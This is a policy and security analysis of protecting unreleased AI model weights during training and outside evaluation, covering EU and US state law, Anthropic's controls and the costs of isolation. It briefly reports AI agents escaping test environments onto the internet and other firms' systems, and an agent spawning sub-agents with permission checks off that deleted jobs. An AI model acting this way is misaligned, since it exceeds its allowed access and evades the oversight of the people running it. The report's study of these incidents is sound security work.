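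Neither developer was protecting its weights at close to SL5, and neither leak shows what a state could do. But both developers gave up control when they sent out files, so nobody had to break into a training cluster, and encryption inside the developers' own networks could not have helped. An outsider who can only send questions to a model on the developer's machines never holds the weights.

### How to let outside evaluators test an unreleased model

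Outside testing before release also tempts developers to hand over a copy of the model. In 2026 governments wanted to examine models that few customers could use. As of May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, only the UK's AI Security Institute had been able to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview directly, while OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. When reporters asked how the Commission would keep such access from becoming a security risk, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

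Thorough testing requires more than chat access to a model. The EU Code says evaluators should, where appropriate, have access to the model's internal values, its gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the same passage, developers should account for the security risks of that access and protect against them. However, RAND warned against interfaces of this kind.

At the outbound cap of 790 bytes per second, about 1.9 GB can leave an enclave in four weeks, enough for nearly 500 million tokens of answers if nothing else uses the cap. Internal values take up far more space. If each layer represents a token as 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, 1.9 GB would hold one layer's values for only about 95,000 tokens. Evaluators who need such data would have to run their analysis programs inside the enclave and take out the results, and the developer would first have to review and sign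 the programs. Evaluators who want to keep their tests secret from the developer may object to that review.

Evaluation also gives a model with few safeguards access to tools for causing harm. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that an OpenAI agent taking a hacking test in July 2026 used an unknown flaw to get from its test environment onto the internet, and then into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had reached other organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left a connection open. The article doesn't mention any theft of weights. But evaluation machines hold complete copies of the model, so the test environments should run on separate machines, as in reinforcement learning.

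### What the law requires for unreleased weights

The EU's rules are the most detailed. The AI Act places extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, and it presumes a model is one of these if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If each accelerator in the example run sustained 400 trillion operations per second, the run would pass that threshold on about day 18 and use about 3 × 10^25 operations in total.

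Following the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume a company that does so complies with the Act. The European Commission's text says that security must cover a model's entire lifecycle, including its development, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. For unreleased weights, it lists these measures, among others:

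- a registry of every device and location that stores weights
- encryption with at least 256-bit security during transport and storage, with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip in the server
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
- limits on output, and a review at least every six months of who and what can reach the weights.

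Several of these measures are awkward to apply to training. If keys were held only in one server's security chip, losing the server would mean losing the keys. RAND's SL4 rule has the same problem, but the Code allows alternatives that achieve the same objective. An unencrypted crash dump would also breach the rule on memory. A registry of locations is much more practical than a list of 4,100 separate checkpoints.

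Two provisions weaken the Code for unfinished models. It lets developers phase in security as a model's capabilities grow, so early checkpoints can be left exposed. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are public. If the best public model matched the example model at its halfway point, a developer might claim that 27 days of checkpoints were exempt, although a thief could finish training them. A regulator could answer that the run produces a single model and that the duty covers its whole lifecycle. The Code also doesn't explicitly require protection against states. Each developer sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers and "other expected threat actors".

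California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe specific measures or a minimum level of protection, so a developer with modest protection complies if it describes that protection honestly and keeps to it.

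The law's definitions leave some doubt about when protection of weights begins. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. But the law defines model weights as the numbers in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. On a strict reading, the weights in a run planned for 5 × 10^26 operations would qualify only after the first 20 percent of those operations. A developer would be unwise to rely on that reading, though the text doesn't rule it out.

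SB 53 also requires a developer to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A stolen checkpoint seldom causes harm within days, so the state might not learn of the theft until someone has misused the model. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a pre-release test doesn't trigger the public report that a launch would.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses nearly the same framework. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical contents, including the protection of unreleased weights. New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Because this rule covers development, it applies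 to a company that is still training its model.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Most advanced general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Rule on unreleased weights | A list of measures, with alternatives allowed | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
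| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days for the first report, and 5 days for a serious security breach such as theft of weights | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports the EU's largest fine. The two state laws apply their framework rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom a fine of $1 million is small. The rule against misleading statements may matter more, because a company that publicly overstates its security takes on legal risk.

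### What regulators have asked so far

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set asked about safety, outside evaluations, monitoring after release, and security against physical, human and AI-related threats to the models. The Commission didn't name the recipients. A separate set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

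In Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy said that all the companies had answered the security questions by November. The Commission was still analysing the replies, and on 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. The vice-president complained that the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

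The Act may not cover a model still in development. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt it applies to the summer's incidents. A Commission official disagreed, at least for cases where a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Stealing weights during a training run would raise the same dispute, and an immediate effect on the market would be harder to show.

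### How long to protect a model that never reaches the market

A developer may finish a model and decide not to sell it, or offer it only to a few partners, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies. Withholding or restricting a model does not make its weights less valuable to a thief. If the developer held the model back because of what it can do, the weights are probably among the most dangerous it owns.

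A withheld model is also easy to neglect. It has no customers, its team may have moved on to the next run, and its last checkpoints may sit in cheaper storage alongside older ones. The EU Code and the state laws both cover unreleased weights and set no end date based on the model's age, so a developer's duty continues after it cancels a launch.

Developers have good reasons to keep such a model. They may want to train it further, use it as the starting point for a safer version, or study why it behaved badly. Each of these uses needs only a few checkpoints. A developer could keep the final one and perhaps one from the end of each training stage, protect them under the same rules as a model in use, and destroy the keys to the rest. For the example run, that would reduce the number of stored checkpoints from more than a hundred to fewer than ten.

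## What do AI companies do today, and what would stricter confinement cost them?

The law lets developers choose most of the measures that protect unreleased weights, and developers disclose those measures only in part. Anthropic has described in some detail how it protects weights in general, but it has left out most of what matters during training, such as how many checkpoints it keeps and which jobs can read them.

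### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3, though they cover many of the same attackers. Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls and singled out four:

- Limits on outbound bandwidth slow the flow of data out of the systems that hold weights. Anthropic called them preliminary and experimental.
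- An employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically.
- Employees' devices run only approved programs.
- Engineers have to cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code, and some changes need extra reviewers.

To set the bandwidth limits, engineers first had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which was useful in itself. A developer would need the same inventory before capping a training cluster's bandwidth. Anthropic expects to tighten the limits until an intruder would have great difficulty taking the weights unnoticed, and said it may eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks.

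The 2025 descriptions leave several questions open for a training run.

| Control | What Anthropic left open |
|---|---|
| Outbound bandwidth limits | The rate, and whether training clusters and checkpoint stores are behind the limit |
| Two-party approval | Whether automated jobs that load checkpoints need it |
| Restricted storage locations | How many checkpoints the company keeps, and for how long |
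| Approved programs only | Whether the rule also covers training servers |

ASL-3 is also not meant to stop the people who run the training cluster. It covers criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those without even temporary access to systems that process weights. Insiders who have such access or can request it count as sophisticated and are out of scope, as are states that specifically target the company. In its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) dates the exclusion of sophisticated insiders to 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. The earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

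RAND's SL3 covers insiders who already have access, so ASL-3 is narrower on this point. Two-party approval still makes theft harder for a cluster engineer, but Anthropic doesn't claim it would stop a determined one.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and provides for a public roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarizes the latest report, which has an appendix listing ten weight-security controls. Besides those from 2025, they include hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and which controls they apply to. The redactions keep useful information from attackers, but outsiders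 can't tell which controls have exceptions.

### How much outsiders have checked

Anthropic holds several security certifications that required outside audits, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. These certifications are weak evidence of checkpoint security, since the Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints. Outside experts also reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements that the company called important, but it didn't name the reviewers or describe their suggestions.

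According to rud.is, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat the system that monitors AI use inside Anthropic. They found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The system is designed to detect misbehaving AI agents, so the test provides little evidence of how well the company would stop somebody from stealing a checkpoint.

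The same Risk Report describes an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

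Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the incident, though its automated monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. The incident matters for confinement because software that can delete other people's jobs may also be able to start new ones, and a program started on a training server can read the weights there.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

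In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, compared other companies' public commitments with the report's security levels. He found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He also found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

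His criticism applies to the versions of the two frameworks in force when he wrote, and to what the companies had promised publicly. A company may protect its weights better than it has promised to. But outsiders can hold a company to a public promise, and they could not have learned from either of these how the company handles a checkpoint in the middle of a run.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is better evidence of what a company will do under pressure. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that OpenAI was slowing the model's release because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), reported that OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI was therefore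 willing to delay its own engineers' work for security, though its stated concern was what the model could do rather than that somebody might steal it.

### Where companies stand on RAND's scale

No company publishes its security level, so outsiders rely on informed guesses. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but said some still seemed to be at a much lower level. She also said that researchers sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected companies to end this. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a company that still permitted laptop copies had not finished SL2.

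The newest evidence is Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to rud.is, the company said in it that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect its weights from state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic can't know its competitors' defences in detail, but it had little reason to understate its own. The assessment fits Thiergart's estimate and suggests that nobody had completed SL4 by mid-2026.

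Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. As companies make it harder to copy a model through its answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

Work on SL5 may finish too late for the models that need it most. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it considers it likely that, without extra effort, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields including AI. If both timelines are right, the most valuable weights would spend at least a year under protection weaker than SL5.

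### What stricter rules would cost a training run

Companies have found the measures aimed at criminals manageable. Anthropic says that ASL-3 "did prove feasible". In May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related jobs, at the low end of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. It reported that the signing and review rules did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped review routine changes. These are the company's own judgements. None of the measures isolates a cluster.

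Isolation would reduce productivity more, but nobody has published a measurement. Anthropic has come closest. In 2026 it built prototype environments with extreme security restrictions and ran real workloads in them to learn how much productivity it would lose. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the project's goals, but it gave no figure for the loss.

How much time a training run would lose by allowing only signed code depends on whether training can continue while a change awaits approval. On ByteDance's platform, engineers changing code or data caused 17 percent of stops. At that share, about 79 of the 466 stops in Meta's Llama 3 run would have been for such changes. If each change stopped the run for an hour of testing and signing, the run would lose 6 percent of its time. If each change stopped the run for 24 hours, RAND's example of a delay at SL4, the waits would add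 up to more time than the run itself.

The old version of the training program could usually keep running during the wait. The delay would matter most when that version had crashed or was producing a bad model. A developer could limit such delays by getting several versions approved in advance, so that engineers could switch to another one without a new review.

AI could speed up the reviews, as it does at Anthropic, but confinement is also meant to guard against the models themselves. Thiergart argues that developers should treat their models as possible insider threats, and a model that reviews the code for its successor's enclave would be well placed to let a flaw through. Anthropic's practice of using AI mainly for less sensitive files is therefore a sensible limit, but the speed of human reviewers would still determine how quickly code that touches weights gets reviewed.

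Security rules can also stop work that has nothing wrong with it. In August 2026 Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built better monitoring, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If the example model's reinforcement learning stopped for three weeks, it would miss about 130 training steps. The accelerators could do other work in the meantime, so the developer would mainly lose time.

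Smaller rules can have a similar effect. If a developer required its training program's accounts to re-authenticate every hour, they would do so about 1,300 times during the example run. A failure in the authentication service could then stop checkpoints from reaching storage. RAND would accept such interruptions at SL5, but a company racing its competitors may not.

| Stricter rule | What it costs | How good the evidence is |
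|---|---|---|
| Signed code only | About 6 percent of the run if each change stops it for an hour | A calculation that combines two companies' figures |
| Confidential computing | Training 11 to 13 percent slower at 16 bits | One vendor's tests on a single server |
| Isolated network | Slower debugging, and engineers have to work inside | Anthropic tested it but published no figure |
| Strict monitoring before risky training continues | Several weeks for some of the work | One company's experience in 2026 |
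| Shielded buildings and more secure chips | Several years of preparation, and possibly tens of billions of dollars | Nevo's estimate for government-led facilities |

### How many people need access?

RAND's experts disagreed about whether to limit weight access to the low tens of people, and RAND suggested a cap of 50 for its isolated room.

A rough staffing calculation shows where a cap would start to cause problems. At SL5 nobody may work on the system alone, so every repair needs at least two people present. Keeping two people on site around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, which requires nine people working 40 hours each. Having separate pairs for the network, storage and training software would require about 25 people, before allowing for holidays or illness.

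A cap of 50 would therefore be enough to operate one run, but it could leave only about 25 places for others who want to work directly with the weights, such as interpretability researchers. A cap of 20 would require automated tools to handle nearly all faults at night, as they did in Meta's run, and one pair of generalists to handle the rest. Both sides in RAND's interviews may have been right about different jobs, since operating a cluster takes a few dozen people, while researchers who want direct access could number in the hundreds.

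Better tools would let those researchers work without joining the group. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to give researchers easy-to-use software that doesn't expose the weights directly. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a more ambitious trial, in which all internal research and training would use programming interfaces instead of direct access to the weights. The company's candidates for long-term security projects in February 2026 included this trial and a study of whether confidential computing could cover all of its model development, but it chose two others. Either of the rejected projects would have helped answer questions that remain open for training.

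Who has access matters as much as how many people do. Thiergart, who supports SL5, acknowledges that companies could lose staff under it. A very large share of the technical employees at American AI companies are not US citizens, and some may be in jobs that nobody else can fill. She considers government security clearances too slow for the industry, and thinks the strict compartmentalization used in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. She also doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

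The draft SL5 Standard, which her group published the following year, eases the last problem because most staff could work from distant offices on the wider SL5 Network. Only people who need to read weights or raw logs would have to be on site, and the staffing calculation suggests this could be a few dozen people for each run. Vetting that many foreign employees is still a problem, but a much smaller one than vetting a whole company.

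### Would companies ever adopt isolation?

Some security practitioners expect that AI companies won't adopt confinement this strict. One critic with long experience of high-assurance systems argued in an online discussion that the isolation requirement alone would lead companies to reject RAND's SL5 measures, and that the supply-chain requirements alone would too. He agreed that the measures were necessary, but said that in his experience, organizations that hear what a high level of protection requires usually refuse, then adopt something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. He also doubted that even the full set of measures would protect weights in active use for two years against a top-priority operation by a leading state.

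Anthropic's record in 2026 partly supports him. In May the company postponed its isolation project to September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. It wrote that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The prototype it finished in the autumn mostly did not address physical security. A developer that isolated its network without securing the building would still be exposed to a state that could get somebody inside.

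But Anthropic did not drop the idea. In October it said that it had begun to put controls from the project into its working systems and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. Anthropic has been open about which attackers its current protections are not meant to stop, rather than presenting weaker protections as equivalent to stronger ones.

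Supporters of isolation reply that much of the burden comes from adding it late. A company can design a new building for an enclave instead of rebuilding an old one, and can develop and test its tools before a training run depends on them. After this preparation, the task force's three-to-six-month switch to SL5 would let developers put off most of the productivity loss until they decide a model needs protection.

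The argument is strong for buildings and chips, which take years, and weaker for working habits. Engineers who have always debugged by logging in to a server won't learn to work well without that access in six months unless they have practised on real runs. Developers could start by running one medium-sized training job a year under enclave rules, which would show how much time each rule adds and test the critics' claim fairly. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview for people considering work in the field, describes security teams at AI companies as trying to increase protection without slowing development. It also mentions a separate group, Intelligence Security Lab, that is working on highly secure clusters, so some of the preparation may happen outside the companies.

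### Who should pay for SL5?

Nevo doesn't expect competition to produce enough security. If a state planted a hidden flaw in a company's model for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer, so the company has too little reason to prevent this. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't.

He therefore proposes a national programme in the United States, led by the White House and lasting two to three years. Government agencies would fund research on tamper-resistant hardware, help companies check their software and staff, and attack the companies' systems every quarter with the methods a hostile state would use. They would also build secure data centres in three stages:

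1. A study would establish what an SL5 data centre requires and whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted.
2. Small pilot sites would run finished models, but not pre-train new ones, to test the technology and train staff.
3. The government would build full-scale facilities with the companies at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as with the US national laboratories.

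Nevo describes the aim as having the option of SL5, which companies or the government could use once a model became important enough. Developing the option would not by itself slow AI research. But the money would be spent even if no one used it, and government ownership of the buildings would raise questions about who controls the models inside.

Public funding has some wider support. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially, and the leaders they consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance. This agreement is not fully independent, because Nevo is one of the paper's senior authors. Several other authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the paper's recommendations, as the paper discloses.

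For training, the pilot stage is the weakest part of the plan. Starting with inference is reasonable because a small site can do it, and Anthropic plans to start there too. However, such a site would never have to restart thousands of accelerators after a failure or save 12 TB every 19 minutes. It would show whether staff can tolerate the building and the outbound limits, but the hardest engineering questions would remain until the full-scale facility.

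Nevo also suggests that pilot sites could house models in an emergency if they turn out to be dangerous after training. This would protect the copy that was moved, but the training checkpoints would still be in the old cluster. The move would do little good until the developer had found and destroyed every earlier copy, including any an intruder had already taken. A second, small pilot for training would be a useful addition. Even a few hundred accelerators running under enclave rules for a month would test signed updates, encrypted restores and fault-finding without raw logs.
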